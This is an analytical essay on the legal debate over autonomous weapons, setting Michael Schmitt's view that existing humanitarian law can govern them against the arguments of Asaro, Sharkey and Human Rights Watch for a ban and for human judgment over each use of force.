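# The human judgment argument against autonomous weapons: Asaro, Sharkey and Docherty versus Michael N. Schmitt

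## Schmitt's legal argument and the campaigners who opposed it

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense adopted a similar definition in a November 2012 directive. It covers some systems that armed forces had already used for years, such as the American ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot, which can fire at incoming missiles on their own while a human operator watches and can override them. The dispute is about future machines that would find and attack people, vehicles or buildings with nobody supervising the individual strike. Campaigners call these "killer robots" and want a treaty that forbids states to develop, produce or use them. Their opponents think the existing law of war can govern these weapons.

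Michael N. Schmitt made the legal case against the human judgment argument in two 2013 articles, while he chaired the international law department of the US Naval War College. Three campaigners opposed his position. Peter Asaro is a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York who has also worked in artificial intelligence and robot vision. Noel Sharkey is a British roboticist. He and Asaro were among the four founders, in September 2009, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which pressed for limits on military robots. Bonnie Docherty is a lawyer who was a senior researcher in the arms division of Human Rights Watch while also teaching at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC).

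### Who answered whom

Schmitt and Docherty had already argued over Iraq. In 2003 Schmitt published a legal assessment of the conduct of hostilities during the invasion. Docherty, with Dinah PoKempner and Marc Garlasco of Human Rights Watch, replied in the same volume of the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* with "Off Target on the Iraq Campaign: A Response to Professor Schmitt".

The argument over robots began before Schmitt joined it. The founders of the robot arms control committee called for talks on a prohibition soon after forming it, and Sharkey was publishing papers against autonomous targeting by 2009. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) then tried to ground a ban in human rights and the law of war. He argued mainly against Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who had called a treaty banning such weapons unworkable and ethically questionable. Asaro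 does not mention Schmitt, whose own two articles came out later.

Schmitt entered the debate in response to *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report that Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published on 19 November 2012. In announcing the report, Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons and warned that they would lack the human qualities that act as checks on the killing of civilians. Schmitt (2013) replied in February 2013 with *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. He praised the organisation's reports as deservedly influential but dismissed much of this one as wrong about the facts or the law. His subtitle describes the paper as a reply to "the critics", but Human Rights Watch is the only critic he takes on at length, and he cites neither Asaro nor Sharkey.

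Three months later Schmitt expanded the argument in *Out of the Loop* (2013), written with Jeffrey Thurnher, an army lieutenant colonel on the same faculty. The paper draws on more of the campaigners' literature and cites Sharkey in three footnotes. Two cite him as a pessimist about artificial intelligence and sensors. The third, a little oddly, cites him in support of the claim that battle may become too fast for human control. The paper still does not mention Asaro.

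Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) addressed twelve claims made by opponents of a ban, and Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), with Docherty as lead writer, addressed sixteen. Both cite Schmitt by name repeatedly in footnotes but refer to him in the main text only as "one critic". The direct exchange is therefore between Schmitt and Docherty's organisation. Asaro's 2012 article and Sharkey's early papers are relevant to Schmitt's argument but do not reply to it.

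### The legal terms

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or the law of war, governs how warring parties fight. Part of it is in treaties, which bind the states that join them. The rest is customary law, which comes from what states generally do and accept as obligatory, and which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The treaty at issue here is Additional Protocol I of 1977. The United States is not a party to it, but Schmitt and Thurnher regard most of its rules on the conduct of attacks as customary and therefore binding on American forces.

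Anyone planning an attack has three duties under these rules:

- **Distinction** is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality** bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. The test looks forward. An attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths and in the event causes fifteen has not broken the rule, provided that five was not excessive.
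- **Precautions in attack** are the duty to verify targets, choose the least harmful feasible means and cancel attacks that prove unlawful.

A weapon is unlawful per se when using it is illegal whatever the target. Biological weapons are the standard example, because a state may not use them even against enemy troops. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier can use it unlawfully, for instance by shooting a civilian.

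### The argument step by step

Schmitt mainly objects that *Losing Humanity* conflates these two kinds of illegality. Human Rights Watch had found that fully autonomous weapons appeared incapable of following the rules of distinction and proportionality, and had concluded that states should ban them. Schmitt replies that breaking those rules usually makes only the particular attack illegal, and that a whole class of weapons is illegal only if it fails one of the tests for weapons as such.

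Leaving aside treaties against particular weapons, Schmitt finds three of these tests, all in Additional Protocol I and all part of customary law. Article 35(2) forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injury to combatants that serves no military purpose. Autonomy has no bearing on this, because the rule concerns what the weapon does to the person it hits, not how the attacker chose that person. If someone armed a robot with a bomb whose fragments surgeons would struggle to find in a wounded soldier, the combination would be illegal, but only because of the bomb.

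Article 51(4)(b) prohibits weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. Most of the disagreement is about this rule, and Schmitt uses two examples, the Scud missile and the empty desert, to address it.

Article 51(4)(c) prohibits weapons whose effects an attacker cannot control even when they hit the right target. Schmitt's examples are a contagion that spreads beyond the soldiers it infects and malware likely to escape into civilian networks. An autonomous system might deliver either, but need not. Schmitt does not directly address the possible objection that unpredictable software is itself an uncontrollable effect, but his remarks on malfunction suggest an answer. He compares a robot that strays outside its parameters to a missile that loses guidance, and notes that weapons have been liable to malfunction since the catapult.

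Human Rights Watch had also appealed to the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that leaves people protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. Schmitt thinks so much other law now exists that the clause rarely applies.

Schmitt argues that every remaining objection concerns how the weapons are used, which existing law already governs. An operator who sends a machine that cannot recognise civilians into a place where civilians and fighters mix commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon where it is likely to cause excessive civilian harm violates proportionality. Schmitt puts most weight on precautions, which he faults *Losing Humanity* for leaving out. If a human-controlled weapon would achieve the same military result with less harm to civilians and without significant risk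 to its operator, the law requires the attacker to use it instead of the autonomous one. He admits that this requirement has a fair amount of "elasticity", because it depends on which alternatives are feasible at the time.

Another objection concerns the call for a treaty. If no autonomous weapon could meet the legal standards that Human Rights Watch cites, customary law would already prohibit them all, and a new treaty would only repeat that prohibition. If some could comply, the legal case against the whole class would fail.

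### The Scud missile and the empty desert

The Scud missiles Iraq fired during the Gulf War of 1990–91 were inaccurate, but Schmitt argues that they were not unlawful per se, because Iraq could have fired them at troops in open desert, and they did strike very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians. Iraq broke the law when it launched them at cities, because they were too inaccurate to reliably hit any of the military objectives there.

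Schmitt then applies this reasoning to robots. A machine that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian could still lawfully be used against a tank formation in a remote part of the desert, or launched from a warship on the high seas far from any shipping route, because there are no civilians there for it to mistake for soldiers. The machine is therefore not unlawful per se, although using it to attack on a road that carries both military and civilian traffic would be illegal.

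Schmitt's desert example is effective because it works even if the campaigners' premise is true. Human Rights Watch had said that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to distinguish soldiers from civilians, especially in present-day conflicts. Schmitt disputes this too, but his argument needs only one setting where the weapons could be used lawfully.

Schmitt judges a weapon by its intended use. A system designed to attack people in cities is unlawful per se if it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, even if it could be used lawfully in a desert. A system meant for empty places must have a limit, in its range or its programming, that keeps it out of inhabited ones. Schmitt and Thurnher add that it arguably needs a time limit as well, since few areas stay empty of civilians for good. Schmitt therefore concludes that autonomous weapons as a class are not unlawful per se. Some systems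 would be, though he considers this very unlikely for any given one.

The desert example also has a gap, because a desert without civilians may still contain wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects too. A machine that cannot recognise a civilian will presumably not recognise a tank crew with their hands up. Human Rights Watch and IHRC mention such soldiers when they discuss distinction in general, but they do not use the point against the desert example. The objection would probably narrow Schmitt's claim without defeating it. Pilots already fire missiles at targets beyond visual range, where they could not see a surrender either, and Schmitt notes that nobody has seriously called those weapons unlawful per se. A single autonomous strike on a moving column looks much like such an attack, but the comparison does not extend to a machine that stays in the area and hunts survivors.

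### The campaigners' reply

The reply that Human Rights Watch did make concerns what happens after the weapon leaves the thought experiment. Human Rights Watch and IHRC quote Schmitt's remark that not every battlespace contains civilians, and answer that one can almost always construct a case in which a widely condemned weapon would comply with the general rules. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, used to do exactly this. They pointed to the lone military target in an unpopulated desert. Armed forces went on to use the weapons widely in populated areas, and Human Rights Watch gives Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006 as instances. Once states have produced and stockpiled a weapon, the argument runs, they rarely keep it to the narrow setting that made it look acceptable. (By 2016 the footnote for the desert scenario cites Anderson and Waxman, with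 Daniel Reisner, instead of Schmitt.)

Schmitt said that a lawful use exists, and the reply that unlawful uses will follow does not refute him, because both can be true. The 2014 paper nearly concedes this when it says that the small chance of lawful use should not stand in the way of a prohibition, which is a claim about what the law should become. Similarly, states that wanted to eliminate cluster munitions negotiated a convention in 2008, and they would have had much less reason to do so if the general rules had already made the weapons illegal in themselves.

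The reply can be turned into a legal argument using material that Schmitt provides. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons before they adopt them, and he quotes the drafters' explanation that the reviewer must consider a weapon's "normal or expected use". If a state buys a system for the desert but expects to use it in towns, the review must cover its use in towns. But the drafters also said that states need not foresee every possible misuse, so a general tendency of weapons to spread would not be enough. One would need evidence about a particular system and a particular army, and the argument would rule out only that system.

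The reply works much better as an argument about policy. Its evidence comes from one type of weapon and two wars, and Human Rights Watch doesn't count the weapons that stayed confined to niche uses. Still, Schmitt concedes that the unlawful use of lawful weapons is "far from rare", and that problem could arise if the law depends on every commander using autonomous weapons only in suitable places, such as deserts. Human Rights Watch and IHRC make the same point about precautions, saying that some belligerents have little respect for the rule and that others who generally obey it may be tempted to break it in dire circumstances.

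The campaigners also reject the charge that a treaty would be redundant. They argue that IHL mostly governs the use of weapons, whereas a treaty could also stop states from developing and producing them. It would replace case-by-case judgments with one rule, and the stigma it created might restrain even states that refused to join. This seems right, because redundancy is a serious objection only where everyone agrees that the weapons are illegal, and here they plainly do not. Overlap with existing law has not stopped states from making treaties before. Biological weapons are Schmitt's own example of a weapon unlawful per se, and they are also the subject of a 1972 convention.

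Like the campaigners, Schmitt also argues from policy. He calls a ban premature because in 2013 no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage, and he warns that a ban might deprive commanders of a tool that would spare civilians. He acknowledges that nobody could yet show that autonomous systems would do less harm than human-operated ones, but says that nobody could rule it out. His policy argument is therefore a forecast, as theirs is, and he has less history to base it on.

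One objection would apply even in the desert example, and it rests on existing law, as Schmitt's own argument does. Asaro holds that IHL implicitly requires a human to decide on each use of lethal force. If he is right, the absence of civilians makes no difference, because the machine would still be deciding to kill the tank crew.

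## Legal texts: does the law of war require a human to decide?

No treaty in force states that a human being must decide on each use of lethal force. Asaro claims that the requirement is implicit in the rules on distinction, proportionality and military necessity. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can apply the rules of IHL mechanically. They need interpretation in every new situation, and their authors presupposed that human beings would do the interpreting.
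2. The rules impose a duty to deliberate about the lives at stake. A process that reached the right result without deliberation would not fulfil it.
3. A commander can hand the authority to kill only to another responsible human being, whom the commander must then oversee. A machine is not a responsible agent.
4. So a human must decide in each case, however well a machine performs.

### Direct participation and due process

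Asaro's main example of interpretation concerns civilians who fight. They lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes IHL, published guidance on what counts as direct participation. Asaro goes through its three tests, all of which an act must meet. The first, threshold of harm, requires that the act be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. The second, direct causation, requires that the act cause the harm in one step or be an integral part of a coordinated operation that causes it. The third, belligerent nexus, requires that the act be designed to help one side in the conflict and hurt another, which excludes civil unrest and self-defence against unlawful violence.

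A man firing a rifle from a rooftop may be covering an insurgent retreat or keeping looters out of his shop, and a camera could record the same image either way. To tell the two cases apart, an attacker has to understand the tactical situation, the likely consequences of the man's act and what the man thinks he is doing. Asaro notes that the ICRC calls these tests guidelines, which he takes as a sign that they are meant to guide a moral agent's judgment.

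The example is good, but it covers only one kind of target. Identifying an enemy warship doesn't require inquiring into anyone's intentions, yet Asaro's conclusion applies to the warship's crew too. Even where interpretation is needed, a future machine might interpret well enough. Asaro sees this, and separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make such decisions acceptably from the moral question of whether it ought to. His conclusion therefore depends mostly on the premises about deliberation and delegation.

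Asaro supports the deliberation premise by analogy with a court. He thinks a program should not replace judges and juries, however few mistakes it makes, because it would undermine due process. He understands due process as the right to question the rules and their application to one's own case, and to appeal to human understanding. In war, he argues, distinction likewise requires more than sorting combatants from civilians, because somebody must also consider the life that an attack may end.

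The analogy is weaker than it looks. IHL permits a tank gunner to shoot an enemy soldier simply for being an enemy combatant, without a hearing or an appeal, so automating the shot takes no procedural rights away from the soldier. Asaro can still claim that killing must not be arbitrary, and that this cannot be guaranteed without human control. But that claim rests mainly on human rights law, and lawyers generally give IHL precedence in hostilities as the more specific law. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue that human rights law might itself count as the more specific law for concerns, such as human control, that nobody anticipated when states codified IHL. This would help Asaro a good deal, but it is a proposal about how lawyers might come to read the law.

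Asaro thinks that the person in the decision chain needs time to deliberate, suitable training and adequate information, and must be accountable for the result. He says that a poorly trained operator who presses a button to approve each target listed on a screen may be no better than an automaton. Human soldiers often decide under worse conditions. Asaro replies that we excuse people who act under duress, but should not design systems around that excuse. He does not object to a machine that advises, even one that identifies civilians better than any soldier, provided that a human makes the decision.

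### Heller's "machine logic"

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen and an adviser on war crimes to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, disputes the premise about interpretation. In reply to his article *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Marta Bo wrote that distinction and proportionality require more than recognising and classifying objects. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, also in reply, wrote that the legal framework was made with human capacities and limitations in mind, which is close to Asaro's view. Heller answered all three in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

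Heller complains that his critics never explain why compliance with IHL always requires human judgment. He reads the law as largely a set of binaries, such as combatant or civilian and fighting or surrendering, which usually depend on visible behaviour. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting. A soldier who privately wants to surrender has not done so until he puts his hands up or shows a white flag. Heller calls this the "machine logic" of IHL and thinks it is deliberate, because frightened soldiers could not follow rules that required them to guess at other people's states of mind.

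Heller's argument is persuasive about uniformed soldiers and tanks. But he concedes that some cases of direct participation need human judgment, and gives Asaro's own example of two boys playing with toy guns, on which the two largely agree. His binaries also leave out proportionality, and no one can observe whether expected civilian harm is "excessive". Heller has shown that the difficulty of interpretation can't justify requiring a human decision in every engagement, but he hasn't shown that this difficulty is rare in current wars.

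Bo also raised a version of Asaro's worry about the operator at the screen. She argued that armed forces mostly combine people with machines, and that people tend to trust a machine's recommendations too much. Heller accepts that this automation bias is real but says it does harm only when the recommendations are wrong. When they are right, the danger is an operator who ignores them. He concludes that we want humans in the loop only when we cannot trust the weapons. But an operator doesn't know beforehand which recommendations are wrong. The time and information that Asaro insists on would allow the operator to find out.

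### Judgment before launch

Schmitt and Thurnher accept much of what the critics say about judgment. In a section headed "Subjectivity", which answers scholars other than Asaro, they agree that the rules on attack require subjective evaluation throughout. An attacker has to put a value on military advantage and decide how much civilian harm would be excessive and how much doubt about a target is too much. Schmitt and Thurnher also concede that machines are unlikely to be able to make such evaluations for the foreseeable future.

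Schmitt and Thurnher argue that humans will still make these judgments, but earlier. People make some of them when they program the system, by setting limits on expected civilian harm and doubt, beyond which it will not attack. During the mission, the machine only checks whether it has reached one of these limits. If it has, it breaks off the attack or refers the decision to an operator. Schmitt and Thurnher compare the limits to rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may fire, which are often stricter than the law.

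They say the decisive moment comes when a commander orders the system into battle. The commander must understand the weapon's range and blast radius and the values that others have built into its software, then judge whether it will behave lawfully in that place. A court or investigator could later ask whether the decision was reasonable, given how many variables the system could assess, how accurately, and how fast conditions were changing.

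Schmitt and Thurnher qualify their argument by acknowledging that as more time passes since the last human input, the risk of results the commander did not anticipate grows and the decision to use the weapon generally becomes less reasonable. For instance, a system might rely on a study of when civilians use a certain road, and that study would become outdated if they changed their habits. Operators may be able to update some systems in flight, but under water or where an enemy jams communications, the launch is probably the last chance for human judgment.

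In August 2015, after more than a thousand researchers had signed an open letter against offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", Schmitt published *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Might be Smarter Than Banning Them* on Just Security. He suggested that a weapon would arguably be under meaningful human control if its operators could easily recall it, if its programming narrowly limited what it could attack, or if its designers had carefully controlled how and how much it learned. He repeated that, unless a system attacks only when little or no civilian harm is expected, it becomes less reliable on proportionality the longer it travels, and he added that the same happens the farther it travels. He also admitted that surrender poses a challenge, and that the possibility of a machine learning the wrong lesson gave him "great pause". He still thought a ban premature but did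 not rule one out later. He suggested that states would more easily accept treaty limits on autonomous weapons in cities.

By then Schmitt was saying that regulation might reasonably aim for human control. The remaining disagreement is about what the human has to decide. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon makes a judgment about a type of target within a given area and period. Asaro wants an informed decision about the particular lives that each use of force will take, which even careful programming cannot provide.

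### The wording of Articles 51 and 57

Asaro cites Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I without analyzing their wording, which supports his argument in some places and Schmitt's in others.

Article 51 consists mostly of prohibitions on kinds of attack. Its proportionality rule covers any attack that "may be expected to cause" excessive civilian harm. Someone has to form that expectation, and in 1977 only a person could have done so. But the article does not specify when the expectation must be formed, so a commander who forms a reasonable one at launch seems to satisfy the wording.

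Article 57(2)(a) is more explicit about people. It places the duty to verify targets, as far as is feasible, on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Delegates to the conference that drafted the protocol disagreed about how far down the ranks this duty goes. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports that Switzerland and Austria thought only higher commands could realistically carry it out. The prevailing view is now broader. The British military manual extends responsibility to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, and the test is whether the person has any discretion over how the attack proceeds. On either view the duty falls on human beings, which supports Asaro's claim that the drafters of IHL had human agents in mind. Yet a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has also planned and decided upon an attack, and the phrase does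 not require a separate decision for each shot.

Much therefore depends on whether "an attack" means the whole mission or each strike, and the phrase can mean either. A weapon that destroys ten vehicles over two days has carried out ten attacks if each strike counts as one, and no human has decided on any of them individually. If the whole mission is the attack, a single human decision covers all ten strikes.

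Sari finds better evidence in the treaty's phrase for what must be verified, "the objectives to be attacked". He takes it to mean the actual people or things that the weapon will hit. An attacker may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Drafts going back to 1958 have the same focus, as does the case law. When a tribunal examined the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. The Lieber Institute at the US military academy observes in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* that an autonomous loitering munition, which circles while it searches, may strike hours or days after activation. Sari concludes that nobody can fully meet the duty to verify when the weapon is switched on.

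This is a difficulty for Schmitt and Thurnher, whose account focuses mostly on the launch. But it does not establish Asaro's conclusion, because a requirement to check each target does not mean that a human must do all the checking. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target legally and confirming that what is about to be hit is the target that was classified. He then asks how operators and machines share these tasks.

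In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues* (2026), the ICRC agrees with Asaro that the rules presuppose human judgment in context, and that humans cannot delegate to a machine the determination that an attack is lawful. Like Schmitt, it allows that judgment to come before launch, but only if users are sure that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole time that it is active, whoever or whatever sets it off. It thinks this is possible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings. The condition is relatively easy to meet when the targets are radars or warships, but much harder when they are people, because their legal status can change just before a strike.

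Article 57(2)(b) creates a further problem. It requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection or that the civilian harm would be excessive, but it does not name who must do this. Sari notes that the ICRC's 1973 draft dealt separately with those who launch an attack, because earlier observations might prove partly wrong and circumstances might change. A critic can argue that a fact has to become apparent to someone, and that a commander who can neither see the target nor recall the weapon has given up the ability to obey. Schmitt can reply that a machine may cancel the attack, and in 2015 he predicted that autonomous weapons would often do this better than people.

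The comparison with existing weapons partly supports Schmitt. Schmitt and Thurnher mention a cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which may fly for a long time after launch. But someone has chosen and checked that missile's target beforehand, whereas no one has done so for a weapon that finds its own. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and Sari reads the duty to verify as continuing until the attack takes place. A weapon that searches a stretch of open sea for twenty minutes can probably meet these requirements, but one that hunts for days near a town, with no link to an operator, probably can't. The articles thus limit how much a single human decision can cover, especially where civilians are near, but they do not contain Asaro's rule that a human must decide in every case.

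### Who would be responsible

The critics' objection about accountability is closely related to Asaro's premise about delegation. Human Rights Watch claimed in 2012 that there was no fair and effective way to assign legal responsibility for a fully autonomous weapon's unlawful acts, and Docherty developed the claim at length in the 2015 report *Mind the Gap*. A machine cannot stand trial, and it may seem unfair to convict an operator for behaviour they could not foresee.

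Schmitt and Thurnher call this a false premise, because a human still decides how to program the system and when to launch it. A programmer who builds it to commit war crimes is liable, and so is an operator who uses it indiscriminately. A commander who knew or should have known about either and did nothing is also liable. In 2015 Schmitt added that states are also responsible for unlawful use by their forces.

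That covers malice and recklessness, but not the commander who carefully decided to use a well-tested weapon that then killed a bus full of people for reasons nobody can reconstruct. The critics are right that there may be no criminal to punish in that case, but the same may be true when a guided missile malfunctions, and the law tolerates that. The objection gets stronger as more of the outcome depends on software that its users cannot predict, and the ICRC argues that such systems may already be unlawful as indiscriminate weapons. Schmitt's own test also counts against such systems, since a commander who does not understand how a weapon will behave can hardly make a reasonable decision to launch it.

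### An existing rule or a reason to make one

A principle can be implicit in the law in two ways. It can be an unwritten rule that already binds states, or an assumption behind the existing rules that gives states a reason to adopt a new rule. Asaro moves between the two. He says that the requirement for human judgment is present in IHL and that a treaty would codify it, but he also proposes to "establish" the duty as an international norm and concludes that killing without human judgment "should be illegal".

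Existing practice is hard to reconcile with a binding rule that a human must decide. An anti-vehicle mine can kill a truck's crew without anyone having decided to attack that truck, and the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* notes that such mines remain permissible if their users follow IHL. The American Phalanx gun, in service on warships since 1980, can search for, track and fire at incoming threats without operator input during the engagement. According to Sari, more than twenty other states have adopted it. Asaro is aware of mines and missile defences and would let negotiators decide whether to exempt borderline cases. Negotiators can write exemptions into a new rule, but the need for them fits poorly with the claim that the law already requires a human decision in every case. The protocol's drafters wrote for human combatants because there were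 no others, which does not show that they meant to exclude anything else.

Some legal scholars who want human control concede this. Shany and Shereshevsky call such control a new and potentially revolutionary requirement, with some support in the general principles of IHL and more in human rights law. Their best point from the structure of IHL is that it permits soldiers to kill lawful targets but does not oblige them to. A soldier can hold back, whereas a machine that follows its instructions perfectly will use all the force the law allows. They use this point in an argument about dignity. It also supports Asaro's premise about deliberation better than the courtroom analogy does, but it is still an argument for making a new rule.

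States have not settled the question. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but as Pentagon policy rather than international law. In August 2026 the ICRC urged governments to begin negotiating a binding instrument using a draft from the UN expert group on these weapons. The group's chair had written in April that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed", according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Schmitt could probably accept that sentence, since he thinks the decision to launch is appropriate human judgment in some contexts. Asaro would want it to specify that human judgment and control are needed for each use of force.

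## Evidence about machines and soldiers: distinction and proportionality

Sharkey's technical objections depend on what machines can do, so evidence can weaken or strengthen them, whereas Asaro's rule would forbid machines to decide on killing however accurate they became. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), Sharkey argued that robots could not tell combatants from non-combatants or ensure that the military advantage of an attack would outweigh the civilian casualties. In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), he added that American military plans since 2004 had envisaged moving in stages from human control of each attack to human supervision, and then to no human involvement.

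### Sharkey's technical case

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, argued that cameras, infrared sensors, sonar and lasers might establish that something was a human being, but not much else. Laboratory software could recognise still faces, but he doubted that it would work on moving people in battle or from the air. He pointed out that British teenagers were defeating surveillance cameras with hooded jackets.

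Better sensors would not have solved the problem Sharkey described. A computer can carry out only a procedure specified in enough detail, and the law does not define a civilian that precisely. Additional Protocol I defines civilians as people who are not combatants, and the 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the matter to common sense. A machine would also need common-sense reasoning and awareness of what was happening around it. Sharkey thought that machines might manage limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years. He suspected that human-level discrimination was computationally intractable, meaning that no computer could do it in a usable time, though he allowed in a footnote for an unforeseen breakthrough.

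His example of a weapon already in service is the Israeli Harpy, which circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives onto any radar that is not friendly. The Harpy recognises its targets well, but it cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft site from one that somebody has put on top of a school. ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* (2014) argues more generally that even a machine that recognises targets better cannot assess whether a target is legitimate or whether the attack as a whole is permissible.

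Sharkey's example of the Harpy belongs under proportionality, although he presents it as a failure of distinction. An enemy air-defence radar is a military objective even when it is on a school roof. But the Harpy cannot detect the children underneath or weigh their lives against the value of the radar.

In the 2012 paper, Sharkey mainly criticizes Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who believed robots could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers. Arkin had designed an "ethical governor", software meant to block any attack that would break the law. Sharkey objects that the governor has no sensors of its own and depends on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. Arkin's design also included "guilt", a single number that rises after each ethical violation and disables the weapon once it passes a threshold. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and thinks words like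 "guilt" mislead lawmakers about what the software does.

He is right about the words, but a cut-out that worked reliably would protect civilians whatever its designer called it. His more damaging observation is that the number rises only when a human tells the machine that a violation has occurred, because the machine cannot recognise one by itself.

### Schmitt on sensors, intentions and deception

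Schmitt thought the critics had the facts wrong. Schmitt and Thurnher write that by 2013 sensors could already measure an object's shape, size and speed, identify its engine type and material, listen to it, and intercept its communications. A machine could also watch a potential target for a long time and wait until no civilians were near. In a footnote, they present Sharkey's 2011 paper *Automating Warfare* as the pessimistic view, quoting its claim that the technology of the time could tell that something resembled a human "but little else".

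Most of the list concerns objects, so it makes a good case that a machine could identify a tank but a much weaker one that it could tell whether a man in a village is fighting. For people, Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that software could calculate doubt. The probability that a person is a combatant would fall sharply if the sensors detected someone small enough to be a child, and rise if the person were carrying or firing a weapon. The machine would hold fire whenever the calculated doubt reached the level at which a reasonable human attacker would hesitate. Schmitt and Thurnher call these examples overly simplistic and admit that measuring doubt precisely would be very hard. They also think machines have an advantage over soldiers, because a machine need not protect itself and could wait to fire until somebody shot at it.

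Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) had made a more specific objection. A soldier must understand the intentions behind a person's actions to tell a fearful civilian from a threatening combatant, and the report said that a robot could not do this. Schmitt again replies by pointing to attacks beyond visual range. The US Navy's Phoenix missile could hit an aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away, too far for the pilot who fired it to see anyone's face.

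This shows that attackers do not always need to read intentions. But it does not extend to the cases Human Rights Watch had in mind, because a pilot firing at long range usually relies on other evidence that the aircraft is hostile, such as its radar emissions or course, whereas there may be no equivalent evidence about a person running towards a checkpoint.

Human Rights Watch also warned that enemies would fool autonomous weapons by hiding their own weapons or exploiting the limits of the machines' sensors. Schmitt replied that weaker forces have pretended to be civilians for centuries, and that nobody has called human-operated weapons indiscriminate because this sometimes works. That is a fair answer to the claim that deception makes a weapon unlawful per se, but he offered no evidence on whether machines are easier to fool than soldiers.

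### The Vincennes and the Black Hawks

Schmitt's evidence about humans consists mainly of two disasters. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew believed was attacking. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew thought it was descending towards them. The official investigation said that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. It used the term "scenario fulfillment" for the way people distort new information to fit what they expect.

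In 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. The pilots had flown close enough to look at the helicopters but mistook them for Iraqi ones. The crew of a radar aircraft monitoring the area also made mistakes.

Schmitt concludes that human judgment can be less reliable than technical indicators, and that a human in the loop is no "panacea". Both cases support the second claim. The *Vincennes* also supports the first, but only for one indicator. The computers measured the aircraft's altitude correctly, which is much simpler than identifying it as an airliner, and they did not decide whether to fire. An autonomous *Vincennes* might have held fire because the aircraft was climbing, or fired because nothing in its data ruled out an attack.

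The Black Hawk case fits the first claim less well. The F-15 pilots had also queried the helicopters electronically and had not received a steady friendly reply, so a machine that relied on that signal could have made the same mistake.

Two disasters also cannot give an error rate. A fair comparison would count the times when a human stopped an attack that the instruments seemed to justify, and such cases rarely lead to an investigation. Sharkey makes a similar objection to Arkin, who was troubled by a US Army survey of the battlefield ethics of American troops in Iraq. Sharkey argues that soldiers sometimes behaving badly does not show that robots would behave better. He would rather spend the money on finding out where soldiers' ethical reasoning fails, and on training and monitoring them.

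Human Rights Watch said that compassion restrains soldiers, and that a dictator's robots would never refuse to fire on his people. Schmitt replied that emotion has also led to atrocities, and named Rwanda, the Balkans, Darfur and Afghanistan. Machines feel no rage, so using them would prevent some crimes. But leaders organised much of the killing in Rwanda, and machines would have carried out their orders. Neither side had figures on how often emotion leads soldiers to spare civilians or to kill them.

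### One civilian per tank

A machine that identified every target correctly could still break the law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025) notes that Article 51's definition of indiscriminate attacks includes a proportionality condition. An attack on a real tank is therefore indiscriminate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem, choosing the weapon and aim that will do the least damage, and a hard one, deciding whether to attack at all. The US military already had software for the easy problem, called "bugsplat". If 200 children were in a school near the target, such software might find a bomb that would kill 50 of them instead of all of them.

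Schmitt and Thurnher largely accept this division. American forces estimate civilian casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that a machine could make similar calculations. But the estimate only determines how senior an officer must approve the attack, and that officer still has to judge the military advantage. An attack that destroys a command post and kills five civilians brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat.

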